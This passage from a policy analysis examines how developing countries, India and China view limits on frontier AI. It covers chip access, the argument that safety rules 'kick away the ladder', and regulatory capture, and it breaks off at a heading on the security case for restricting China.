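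Membership figures support the complaint. Okolo and Raji use the term "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have suffered social and economic marginalisation. As of July 2025, none of these countries was among the 16 signatories of the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding treaty on AI. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had helped to negotiate it, so exclusion from the talks doesn't explain why they hadn't signed. Only four Global Majority countries (Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico) belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies that wrote influential AI principles in 2019, though others, including Brazil and Egypt, have adopted those principles. UNESCO has 194 members, but its recommendation on AI ethics is not binding.

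Small countries can find it hard to take part even in an open forum. On 8 April the Group of 77 (2026) asked the Dialogue's organisers for travel support, interpretation, enough speaking time for every delegation and no simultaneous sessions, since many of its delegations are too small to attend two sessions at once.

Developing countries did get their forum. Kenya represented the Group of 77 through eight months of negotiation over the scientific panel and the Dialogue, and in August 2025 the group joined the consensus that created both (Group of 77, 2025). It warned that its flexibility did not extend to its core priorities, "first and foremost" capacity-building. The Dialogue is a place to exchange experience and find common ground, but it does not produce binding rules. BRICS leaders had asked in Rio for governance centred on the UN and an end to duplicated efforts, but Brazil and ten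 African countries have since signed up to WAICO, a separate organisation.

### Do they oppose limits on frontier AI?

Neither the Rio statement nor any of the Group of 77's four statements rejects pauses, compute caps, capability ceilings or safety tests as such. The table shows what each statement contains and gives the passage that comes closest to rejecting such measures.

| Text | Access | A seat | Closest passage to opposing limits |
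|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS, July 2025 | Critical components, finance, open source | UN at the centre | Avoid "barriers to global AI development and supply chains" |
| Group of 77, August 2025 | Capacity-building | A part in nominations | None |
| Group of 77, April 2026 | Financing, a global AI fund | Travel support, speaking time | Discuss the effects of unilateral coercive measures |
| Group of 77, May 2026 | Technology on preferential terms | A role in setting standards | Don't impose standards that countries can't implement |
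| Group of 77, July 2026 | Permanent capacity-building, voluntary finance | UN as the most legitimate forum | Respect "policy space" |

The Group of 77 came closest to describing AI restraint as containment in its April request, which asked the Dialogue to consider how "unilateral coercive measures" affect developing countries' ability to develop AI and benefit from it. In May, BRICS foreign ministers condemned such measures for "deepening the digital divide", according to a copy of their statement that Backer (2026) posted. They gave economic sanctions and secondary sanctions (penalties on outsiders who trade with the target) as examples. Chinese officials also apply the term to chip licences, but neither group did so.

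Developing countries worry that they may lack the capacity to meet AI standards. The leaders in Rio wanted to stop standard-setting from becoming a barrier to market entry for "smaller companies and developing economies", and the Group of 77 feared rules that its members could not carry out. Technical help or exemptions could address both concerns.

"Policy space" is an older phrase from trade and development talks for a government's freedom to choose its own economic policies. A government could use it to object to a binding cap, because signing one means giving up some of that freedom. It could equally use the phrase to defend regulating AI more strictly than foreign companies would like.

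The BRICS leaders' statement has a heading on the need for a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. The leaders hope AGI will speed up growth, but they want humans to keep "ultimate authority and oversight", and they refer to long-term as well as immediate risks. However, the danger they describe under the AGI heading is that a few actors will control it, which would worsen inequality and make other countries dependent. A cap might slow that concentration of control, while a licensing system that let only a few approved companies continue would make it worse.

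The lack of objections to frontier limits in these documents is weak evidence that the governments would accept such limits. Diplomats drop disputed points from a text that everyone must accept, and these governments had no specific cap to consider. A country with real ambitions in AI might well object once one was proposed. Still, China had a motive and an opportunity to put opposition to frontier limits into these documents, and they contain none. Harsher language is easier to find in China itself. A Fudan University report on BRICS and AI, for example, includes a section on how the "AI power structure" constrains the Global South.

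### Rules at home in Brazil, Indonesia and Africa

Some of these governments are considering restrictions of their own. Brazil's Bill 2338/2023, still before the legislature when Okolo and Raji wrote, would sort AI systems by risk, require an assessment before a system goes on the market and set penalties for violations. Mexico's draft law would require a regulator's approval before deployment. The Brazilian bill covers AI products in general, so its assessment differs from a frontier test, but a government that wants AI assessed before it is sold doesn't object in principle to testing first.

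Indonesia has endorsed several group positions. BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025) welcomed it as a new member, and it later signed the WAICO agreement. It also belongs to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, whose voluntary AI guide of February 2024 calls for humans to control high-risk systems at all times. Access to chips is a practical matter for Indonesia and Brazil, both of which are named in an American chip rule of November 2026.

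The African Union adopted its non-binding continental AI strategy in July 2024. It covers the use of AI for development, African skills and infrastructure, risk, work with industry, and cooperation within Africa and beyond. Okolo and Raji report that its drafters grouped the risks under four headings. Environmental risks include electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centres' use of water. System-level risks are bias and failures of data protection. Structural risks include unemployment and unequal access. Risks to African values include misinformation and the erosion of local knowledge. None of the four headings deals specifically with frontier models that escape human control or help someone build a weapon. The drafters were concerned with harms that African countries already know from mining, oil and imported technology.

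### The charge of digital colonialism

Some critics see AI as a new form of colonial dependence. Okolo and Raji argue that countries short of compute, local data and skilled people depend on models that companies in a few rich countries built for their own societies, and that this dependence strengthens the AI leaders' dominance. They call the result "technological colonialism, wherein Global Majority countries remain subservient to external technological paradigms".

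The European Union's rules tend to spread abroad because companies and governments adapt to its large market. Okolo and Raji argue that this "Brussels Effect" pushes poorer countries into frameworks that "often overlook their unique challenges and priorities". Even a well-meant safety rule can then help rich countries stay dominant, because it was designed for their regulators and companies, and everyone else pays to comply. Rwanda has responded by taking an explicitly decolonial approach in its national AI strategy.

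During the Global Dialogue, two networks of civil-society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, objected to the concentration of AI in a few large companies, particularly American and Chinese ones, according to CADE's *Global South groups call for greater equity in international AI governance*. "The current trajectory of AI innovation is not working for the majority," they wrote in a statement published by CIPESA, an African digital-policy organisation. They proposed a "CERN for AI", a publicly funded network of research centres modelled on Europe's shared physics laboratory, that would give researchers from developing countries access to compute.

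This argument is awkward for China because these critics count Chinese companies among the dominant ones, and Okolo and Raji name Baidu alongside Google and OpenAI. The argument is strongest against detailed product regulation, which a small country may have to copy without the staff to enforce it. It is weaker against a limit on frontier training, which would fall first on the companies whose power the critics want to reduce. It would become stronger again if only the leaders in AI wrote the limit, or if the limit left them as the sole licensed suppliers.

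### The case for stronger rules

The opposing argument is that countries with the least capacity to respond could suffer most from unsafe AI. A criminal in one country can use a model from another to attack a hospital in a third. The BRICS leaders themselves listed fraud, computer attacks and other cybercrime among the misuses that designers should prevent, and the Group of 77 warned that AI could worsen unemployment where social protection is weak. Okolo and Raji counted about 13 African countries with an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025. About 38 had data-protection laws that covered automated processing, but Okolo and Raji consider these laws too narrow to govern AI.

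A government in that position can't test a frontier model itself. If the developer has to pass a serious test before release, every country gets some protection, including those that contribute nothing to the cost. On this view, frontier rules suit poor countries better than product rules do, because the developer does the work.

The argument rests more on reasoning than on measured harm, and delay also hurts people. A better medical or teaching model would help most where doctors and teachers are scarcest. Whether delay does more good than harm depends on how dangerous the next models are and how much of the benefit countries could already get from existing ones.

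Some people and governments in the Global South agree that frontier AI could be catastrophic. Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda were among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, in which they recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In September 2025 the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced at the UN a public appeal for binding international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026. Ressa spoke as a campaigner, and the Bletchley signatories did not commit to any cap on AI.

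The governments themselves make safety conditional on help. In Geneva, the Group of 77 called transparency, accountability and human oversight "essential" and added that "concrete support" must accompany these principles so that all countries can put them into practice.

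## India between development claims and frontier safety

India backed the BRICS statement on a right to AI and belongs to the Group of 77, but it has also signed international texts on the dangers of frontier AI. When an American rule restricted India's access to chips in January 2025, the Indian government negotiated with Washington instead of taking up China's complaint about containment. Within about a year, India had joined an American technology group.

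### From Bletchley to Paris

India signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, at the first of a series of AI summits that Britain began. The United States and China also signed. The Secretariat's *West Needs India To Forge Global Cooperation On AI* argued that the West would need India's help if it wanted developing countries to join such agreements. The day after the declaration, a smaller group of governments, which included neither India nor China, agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models before release.

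Six weeks later India hosted the annual summit of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly democratic governments that India helped found in 2020 and chaired in 2024. China was not a member, as The Quint noted when India joined. At the New Delhi summit, the members made farming a priority for the group and called for fair access to the resources needed for AI research.

In May 2024, at the second AI summit, in Seoul, India, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. China did not sign. The signatories agreed to work out thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them. The agreement is probably the closest India has come to endorsing restraint, because a model can fail a safety test only if the test has a threshold.

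India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced an AI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, together with subsidised chips and a plan for home-grown models. The institute assigns research to universities and other partners on topics such as detecting deepfakes, reducing bias and making a trained model forget particular data. Britain and the United States founded their institutes mainly to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. India has no AI law that would let its institute demand a model from a developer, and no Indian company makes a frontier model for it to test.

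Less than two weeks after that announcement, Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris summit with French President Emmanuel Macron. Modi argued that governing AI includes securing access for the Global South, and described job losses as the disruption people fear most. India and China signed the Paris declaration, but the United States and Britain refused.

### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, from 16 to 20 February 2026, the first to be held in a developing country. Bletchley had been a closed meeting about risk, but India admitted 300,000 people. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) described the India summit as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

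Counts of the declaration's endorsers differ because some joined late. The state broadcaster News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88 at the close, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave 91. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers alongside the text: 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The United States, China and Russia are all on that list.

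The signatories organised the text around seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth. They recognised the importance of making AI resources cheaper and easier to get, so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy AI". They took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for sharing basic resources and supporting local innovation. They also recognised that removing "structural barriers" to research infrastructure could help science. But they promised no chips, money or computing time, and did not mention export controls.

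The declaration contains even less on frontier risk. It doesn't use the words "risk" or "safety", and it doesn't mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. It also omits the thresholds that India and others had agreed in Seoul to work on. In the passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories said it was important to better understand "potential security aspects", and endorsed technical solutions and "industry-led voluntary measures". They also recognised a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice.

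| | Bletchley, November 2023 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Dangers of frontier AI | Spread and use of AI |
| Endorsers | 28 countries and the EU | About 90 countries and organisations |
| Catastrophic harm | Possible, from the most capable models | Absent |
| Developing countries | Welcome for policies that build their capacity | Affordable access, skills, shared examples |
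| What companies agreed to | Government testing before release, in a side statement | Sharing usage data; testing in more languages |

The contrast in the table is a matter of emphasis, since the Bletchley signatories also wanted to help developing countries build capacity, and participants in New Delhi discussed safety outside the declaration. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented the latest International AI Safety Report, which covers dangerous-capability thresholds and tests for them. But the 2026 declaration, which many more governments endorsed, doesn't include a warning about the most capable models like the one endorsed in 2023.

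In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, companies made two promises, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. They would publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use AI, to help governments make policy on jobs and skills, and they would strengthen testing across languages and local settings. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the participants, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. The testing promise has some value for safety, because safeguards tested mainly in English can fail in Hindi or Tamil. Still, 16 companies had promised much more in Seoul, where they undertook to set limits on acceptable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks within those limits.

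India's declaration is also a weaker claim to development than the BRICS statement of July 2025. The BRICS leaders, Modi among them, had asserted a right to AI and asked for access to critical components. The New Delhi signatories asserted no right, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in their text of a few pages. The wording suited the US government, which signed even though Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the summit that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted that the security passage fits the Trump administration's position. India may have weakened its claim to win the American signature, though its own preference for voluntary rules would have led to much the same text.

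### Chips, cloud services and Washington

India's AI developers depend heavily on American hardware. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026), a commentary for the think tank Carnegie India, identifies computing power as the country's main bottleneck and says its existing supply comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Google's own AI processors. The government's Digital India website describes graphics processing units (GPUs), the main type of AI chip, as "primarily manufactured in one country".

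India's response is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. The mission mostly signs up private data-centre companies and subsidises start-ups and researchers who rent those companies' GPUs, rather than buying chips itself. On 25 March 2026 the junior IT minister Jitin Prasada told parliament that the shared pool had 38,231 GPUs at around 65 rupees (roughly 70 US cents) an hour, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Of the 190 approved projects, 78 were with government entities and 46 with start-ups and small firms.

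The pool may have grown since March. In February the government had announced another 20,000 GPUs, and by mid-year the trade report *MeitY adds 24,000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation* put the total at 62,000, with a long-term goal of 200,000. However, the government's Digital India page, last updated on 5 November, still gives "more than 38 thousand". The March figure is therefore the safest, though 62,000 is plausible.

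By a rough calculation, 38,231 chips could together complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in about 15 days and one the size of Grok 4's in a little over a year, if each chip matched Nvidia's H100, a 2022 design, and ran at 40 per cent of its top speed. In practice, the chips are of several types, belong to different companies and serve many users. If all 190 projects needed computing power, each would get about 200 chips. Even 62,000 chips would be around 3 per cent of the 1.8 million B300 equivalents in Huxiu's estimate for one leading American laboratory. That comparison doesn't adjust for India's chips being older.

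A limit on chip sales would therefore harm India, and other countries that cannot yet train frontier models, more than a cap on training would. In January 2025, the Biden administration's diffusion rule put India in a middle tier of countries with restricted access to advanced chips. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

India reached technology agreements with Washington both before and after that decision. Modi and Trump launched two joint initiatives, TRUST and COMPACT, in February 2025. In December, the United States and a group of partners signed Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the AI supply chain from minerals and energy to chips, but India was left out. In January 2026, Washington invited India to join, and India signed on the last day of its own summit. Members seek to give "trusted partners" access to the whole range of AI technology, and Bhandari notes that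 this access so far has no licensing requirement.

When India signed, it also entered a bilateral AI Opportunity Partnership with the United States. IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics* reports that the two governments rejected a "paralysis of fear". Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement* quotes the text, which describes their approach as "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation" and pledges rules that let companies "test, deploy, and scale rapidly". This pledge would make it awkward for India to support a mandatory pause, though it is compatible with safety tests if they are quick.

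The agreements have so far coincided with good access to chips. In November 2026 the US Department of Commerce imposed new licence requirements on chip sales to Singapore, Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia and Thailand, but not to India (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026; Webindia123, *US tightens export controls on advanced AI chips*, 2026). Washington said it was concerned that buyers would pass chips on to countries of concern, so India's omission may reflect a lower smuggling risk rather than a reward for the agreements.

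Access to models and cloud services is less secure. Bhandari wanted assurances that the United States would not arbitrarily withdraw technology that partners had adopted. Three months later, the American order made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to two models, which presumably affected Indians as well. India has few alternatives. American controls have left Chinese firms short of chips, with little hardware to spare for Indian buyers. India might restrict Chinese hardware anyway, as it did Huawei's telecoms equipment. Building at home will be slow. Nolan's report on the summit's outcome puts the accompanying boost at $200 billion, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that shortages of water, energy and grid capacity constrain the expansion of data centres.

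### Why India stayed out of WAICO

India did not sign the WAICO agreement in July 2026, although the other four countries that made up BRICS before its enlargement joined, according to The Week's opinion article *The geopolitics of AI* (2026). The article warned that India could become isolated. India's government does not appear to have published its reasons for not signing.

Unnamed Indian officials said in August 2025 that India could support language welcoming the Chinese body without joining it, according to Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China's Global AI Body*. They spoke before Modi visited China for a summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security group, and one of them added that India could press for international norms from outside. Relations with Washington were at a low point that month because the United States had just raised its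 tariffs on Indian goods to 50 per cent, and Pax Silica did not yet exist. American pressure is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Rivalry with China is a more likely reason for India to keep its distance from WAICO. The two countries have an unresolved border dispute, in which soldiers died in 2020, and Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO. *The Week* suggests security concerns and India's other alignments as possible motives. Two Indian analysts, Kapoor and Saad, stress technological dependence, since a country that wants its own AI gains little by replacing an American supplier with a Chinese one. India also prefers the United Nations as a forum. At the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, the junior foreign minister Kirti Vardhan Singh insisted that this discussion must take place there, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026).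 China also argues for the UN, but it set up WAICO as well.

### Access or conviction?

India continued to make development claims after its access to chips and models improved, which suggests that it wasn't making them only to get that access. The declaration of February 2026 used softer language, but in Geneva, five months after India joined Pax Silica, Singh argued that the Global South must first close its "glaring capacity gaps" before it can take a meaningful part in governing AI. In September the foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, told a meeting of developing countries that AI must not create new divides, as reported in Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026). These speeches may help India to lead the Global South, or discourage Washington from bringing licences back.

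On the other reading, India's government has a settled view that frontier risk matters less than growth and everyday harms. Its domestic policy supports this reading. In March 2024 the IT ministry told companies to get government permission before releasing under-tested AI models, after Google's Gemini gave an answer about Modi that offended officials. Start-ups protested, and within about two weeks the ministry dropped the requirement because of the burden on Indian companies. India had briefly required a form of approval before release, but for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. In its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, the ministry listed loss of control among the risks of AI but recommended no new law, and adopted "Innovation over Restraint" as one of seven principles.

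The order of events also favours the second reading. India was steering the Global Partnership towards farming and access in 2023, and dropped its permission rule in 2024, before the United States restricted India's access to its chips. The wish for access better explains which agreements India signs, and with whom. India followed a similar course in nuclear trade, where it won an exemption from the suppliers' rules in 2008 instead of overturning them.

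India's position may not be settled. It endorsed the warning at Bletchley and the work on thresholds in Seoul, but neither required it to give anything up, and frontier limits would mostly affect foreign companies. Nobody has yet offered India a limit on frontier training together with guaranteed access to chips below that limit. Its conduct suggests that it would bargain over such an offer, mainly about the chips.

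## The charge that safety rules protect those already ahead

India might bargain over a limit on frontier training, but it would have little reason to sign one that mainly protected the leading countries and companies. Critics in trailing states suspect that AI safety rules do this, and they draw on two arguments from other debates. The first, from the history of trade policy, is that rich countries forbid the methods that made them rich. The second, from American disputes over AI regulation, is that large developers use safety rules to keep out small ones.

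### Kicking away the ladder

The image comes from the German economist Friedrich List, who wrote in *The National System of Political Economy* (1841) that whoever reaches the top commonly "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up", so that nobody can follow. He was describing Britain, which had built its industry behind protective duties and restrictions on foreign shipping. Once no other country could compete with its factories, its statesmen recommended free trade to everyone. List cites with approval the French minister Villèle, who told George Canning, the British foreign secretary, in the 1820s that more foreign competition suited England because its industry was so far advanced, and that France would follow when its own factories no longer needed protection.

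List thought that every country with a temperate climate could succeed in manufacturing, which leaves out much of today's Global South. Ha-Joon Chang, a development economist then at Cambridge University, extended the argument to poor countries in general. He argued in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002) that almost all of today's rich countries used tariffs and subsidies to build their industries, and that they now press poorer countries to do without them.

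Chang's evidence goes back to Henry VII, under whom England taxed exports of raw wool and poached skilled workers from the Low Countries. Between 1721 and about 1860, Britain protected its industries much more heavily than France did. From the Civil War to the Second World War, the United States was the most heavily protected economy in the world. Germany, Japan, South Korea and Sweden also promoted chosen industries. Chang accepts that Switzerland and the Netherlands had free trade from the late eighteenth century, but points out that they were already close to the technological frontier and that both copied foreign inventions. Switzerland had no patent law until 1907, and the Netherlands abolished its own in 1869 and had none until 1912.

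Economic historians mostly object to the conclusion Chang draws from these facts. Irwin (2004), in a review of *Kicking Away the Ladder*, argues that growth under tariffs doesn't show that tariffs caused the growth. The United States also had high literacy, widely distributed land, stable government and a large internal market, and might have grown rich despite its trade policy. Irwin cites Stephen Broadberry's finding that America overtook Britain in income per person largely through higher productivity in services rather than in the manufacturing that tariffs protected. Chang also examined only countries that succeeded. Irwin compares this to finding smokers among long-lived people without checking whether smoking was more common among those who died young.

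Later research gives Chang's critics some support. *Did Tariffs Make American Manufacturing Great?* (Klein and Meissner, 2024) compared tariffs and output per worker across American states and industries between 1870 and 1909, using a statistical method meant to isolate the effect of tariffs. It found that tariffs lowered output per worker but generally raised total output, employment and the number of establishments, probably because protection let smaller and less productive firms enter. In slides on the same research, Klein and Meissner (2025) note that very few studies of any economy have tried to establish the causal effects of trade policy. One study they list, by Réka Juhász, supports Chang. It found that French regions better shielded from British yarn during the Napoleonic Wars built more mechanised spinning capacity and kept that advantage afterwards.

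Irwin also denies that developing countries have lost access to the policies rich countries once used. He points out that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main post-war trade treaty, lets developing countries protect selected industries, and that many stopped because the results were poor. This argument is good on tariffs but weaker on patents. A World Trade Organization agreement that took effect in 1995 requires most members to grant 20-year patents, so Switzerland could not repeat its nineteenth-century patent policy today.

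Chang's history comes closest to AI on patents. Chinese developers who train on the outputs of American models are copying the leader, as Swiss firms did, and American companies want governments to stop them. Chip controls also resemble Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery, which lasted until the 1840s, more than they resemble Britain's later advice about free trade. The AI argument is in one respect easier to make than Chang's, because large training runs clearly helped produce the leading models, whereas historians can doubt that tariffs made America rich.

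However, when Britain kicked away the ladder in List's account, it gave up nothing, because it no longer needed its tariffs. A cap on AI training would also restrict the leader. The comparison fits best if the cap is close to the leader's present level and other countries can't get enough chips to reach it, because the leader would then keep what it had built while the others remained behind.

### How a rule becomes a moat

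Investors use "moat" for an advantage that keeps competitors out for years. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation to gain such an advantage, and critics of AI safety rules call the result regulatory capture. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, has accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". An opinion article in the Washington Examiner quoted him and accused the company of trying to pull the ladder up.

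Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team and now invests in AI start-ups, compares AI safety rules to licences for braiding hair. Many American states require hundreds of hours of training before anyone can braid hair for money, although braiding is very safe. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, Ng writes that having no rule in such cases is better than having an excessive one, and he describes years of lobbying to capture regulators or suppress open-source AI.

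In November 2026 Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, wrote that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal". Anthropic insists that it never sought a ban, according to Faisal's *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (2026). Within two days, the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) had reported the attack. Its article *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) also recalled LeCun's earlier comment that DeepSeek's success was a case of open models catching up with closed ones, rather than of China catching up with America.

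There are four main ways in which a rule could have the effect these critics describe. The simplest is a fixed cost. Suppose that testing, audits and lawyers cost every developer $20 million a year, however much it sells. That is 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company earning $50 billion and 20 per cent for one earning $100 million. The larger company would barely notice. The smaller one would have to raise prices, find new investors or cut research. (The $20 million is only an illustration. A cost that rose with a company's sales, or with the number of models it trained, would not favour the larger company in this way.)

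Because licensing takes time, a company with an approved model can keep selling it while a newcomer waits for permission and spends its investors' money. Jai Ramaswamy, chief legal officer of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, complained after a series of Senate forums in late 2023 that large companies had used them to promote licensing. Ramaswamy wrote that licensing would "largely cut out competitors".

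A compute threshold applies a rule only to models trained with more than a set number of operations. A high threshold spares small developers at first, but as computing power gets cheaper, more of them will gradually cross it unless regulators raise it. If the rule requires a licence above the threshold, a newcomer that reaches it also needs a regulator's consent to grow further.

Liability could do the most damage to open-weight developers. Amodei told the US Senate in July 2023 that a company that runs its own model can monitor how people use it and cut off a user, but loses that control once it releases the weights. If the law made developers pay for other people's misuse, a closed developer could reduce its risk by watching its customers. An open-weight developer couldn't, and might have to stop publishing. Start-ups and researchers would then lose access to its models. *Asserting American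 Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) describes open models as "cheap to access" and widely modifiable. The paper comes from lawyers at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in such start-ups, so they are interested parties too.

### What current rules and lobbying show

Amodei responds that Anthropic supports rules with exemptions. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026), a Fortune newsletter issue, quotes him as saying that the company tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies "while advantaging smaller competitors". Many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models.

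The two best-known American state AI safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (which takes effect in January 2027), put their heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies fall into this group in California. Each company must publish a plan for managing severe risks. New York originally defined large developers by compute, but lawmakers switched to California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

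Smaller companies aren't wholly exempt, since SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report about its model, whatever its revenue (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). But New York's law counts a model as frontier only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and it leaves out companies that only use or build on other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A start-up that can pay for a training run that large has already raised a lot of money.

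In the $20 million example, exempting companies with revenue under $500 million would cut the $100 million company's cost from 20 per cent of revenue to nothing. But a company earning $501 million would pay about 4 per cent, while one earning $499 million would pay nothing. The most exposed companies would be those just large enough to challenge the leaders. In practice, a transparency report and a written plan probably cost far less than $20 million. Critics can reasonably worry that a future legislature could add duties or lower the thresholds. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a state agency must review the definitions every year from 2027, which could loosen the rules or tighten them.

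Leading AI companies have lobbied both for and against regulation. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate. Eight days later, he warned that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the EU's planned AI law, though he soon withdrew the threat. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that companies and officials use the race with China to resist oversight. Abiri cites separate submissions to the US government in which OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google stressed global competition.

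OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the firm Andreessen Horowitz fund Leading the Future, a political committee that was building a $125 million fund for candidates who favour lighter rules, according to The Digital Speaker's *The AI’s Rulebook Is Up for Sale*. Andreessen Horowitz's chief lawyer accuses large developers of regulatory capture, yet the firm is spending alongside the president of one of them. In September 2026 the head of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, also argued against a slowdown and advised developers to "run as fast as you can", as Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reported.

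This evidence counts against the idea that safety rules in general are a plan by the leading companies to protect their lead, but any particular rule could still serve that purpose. A company can support a licence it helped design and oppose one it didn't. Brockman himself joined Altman in November 2026 in proposing agreed limits on AI capability.

Even a rule that favours large companies may be worth having. The Fortune newsletter uses restaurants as an example. Big chains probably find health and labour rules easier to meet than family businesses do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with food safety rules. Whether AI rules are also worth having depends on how dangerous AI is. LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026), so he would see only drawbacks in a rule against that danger. Someone who thought the danger serious might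 accept less competition to reduce it.

LeCun can point to a false alarm from 2019, when OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research executive, held back its full GPT-2 model as too dangerous to release. 观察者网 notes that Cornell researchers later scored the credibility of the model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version about half the size. But that mistaken warning is poor evidence about models seven years newer. Ng dismisses human extinction from AI as science fiction, yet he calls the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos a "legitimate risk" and accepts some measures against it.

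### From companies to countries

Chinese commentators extend to states the argument that safety rules protect leading companies from competitors. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) cites Stigler and Sacks. It also quotes Liu Dian of Fudan University on tests, audits and compliance: "The practical effect would be to slow competitors more than the leaders themselves." In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University says Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from cheap Chinese open-source models.

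A rule that burdens start-ups can hold back a country only if it applies to that country's developers. A law that covered only American companies might protect the largest of them from American start-ups, but it would help China. Sacks opposes a federal AI regulator for this reason, arguing that it would "handicap the U.S. relative to China". The Global Times borrows Sacks's argument about capture but leaves out this one. New York's law covers foreign developers who offer their models there, but Epoch AI estimates that the strong Chinese models of 2025 took far less computation to train than the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The claim that safety rules hold China back therefore mainly concerns rules that Washington might persuade other countries, or Beijing itself, to adopt.

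The country's developers would also have to be small in relation to the cost and have nobody to help them pay it. Alibaba isn't small in that sense, since $20 million would be roughly 0.015 per cent of its revenue of about $137 billion in the year to March 2025. A young company such as India's Sarvam AI is closer to the start-up in the example. But a government could cover the cost for a start-up that couldn't pay it, and $20 million is only 1.6 per cent of the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget.

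Some safety rules could hold back even a rich state with excellent engineers. If only American inspectors could approve a frontier model, a Chinese developer would have to show its work to a rival and wait for that rival's permission. If an agreement let existing frontier models stay in use but blocked new ones of equal power, the countries that already had them would keep their lead. An exemption for small companies would not help a state held back by either rule.

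China also regulates its own AI companies. *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (Carr, 2026) describes an extensive Chinese system of assessments, filings, technical standards and government oversight. Chinese developers have advanced quickly under this system, so it is hard to argue that compliance by itself keeps a country behind. Beijing can still object to rules that a rival writes or enforces, since it can change only its own rules when they become too expensive.

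Making developers liable for misuse of their open-weight models would affect countries differently. The Global Times, citing a report by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, said Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of the site's downloads. If only American law imposed this liability, American companies might stop releasing models and leave more of the market to Chinese ones. If many countries adopted the same rule, China would lose one of its main ways of winning users abroad. Countries that can't train a frontier model would lose more, because they would have to pay the few companies still selling access to one.

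## The security case for keeping China behind, and Beijing's answer

Many Americans who support chip controls accept that the controls are meant to hold China back, and they defend that aim on security grounds. Dario Amodei's essay of September 2026 is a useful statement of their case because he calls for American companies to slow down while also demanding tighter restrictions on China.

### Weapons, surveillance and a Chinese lead

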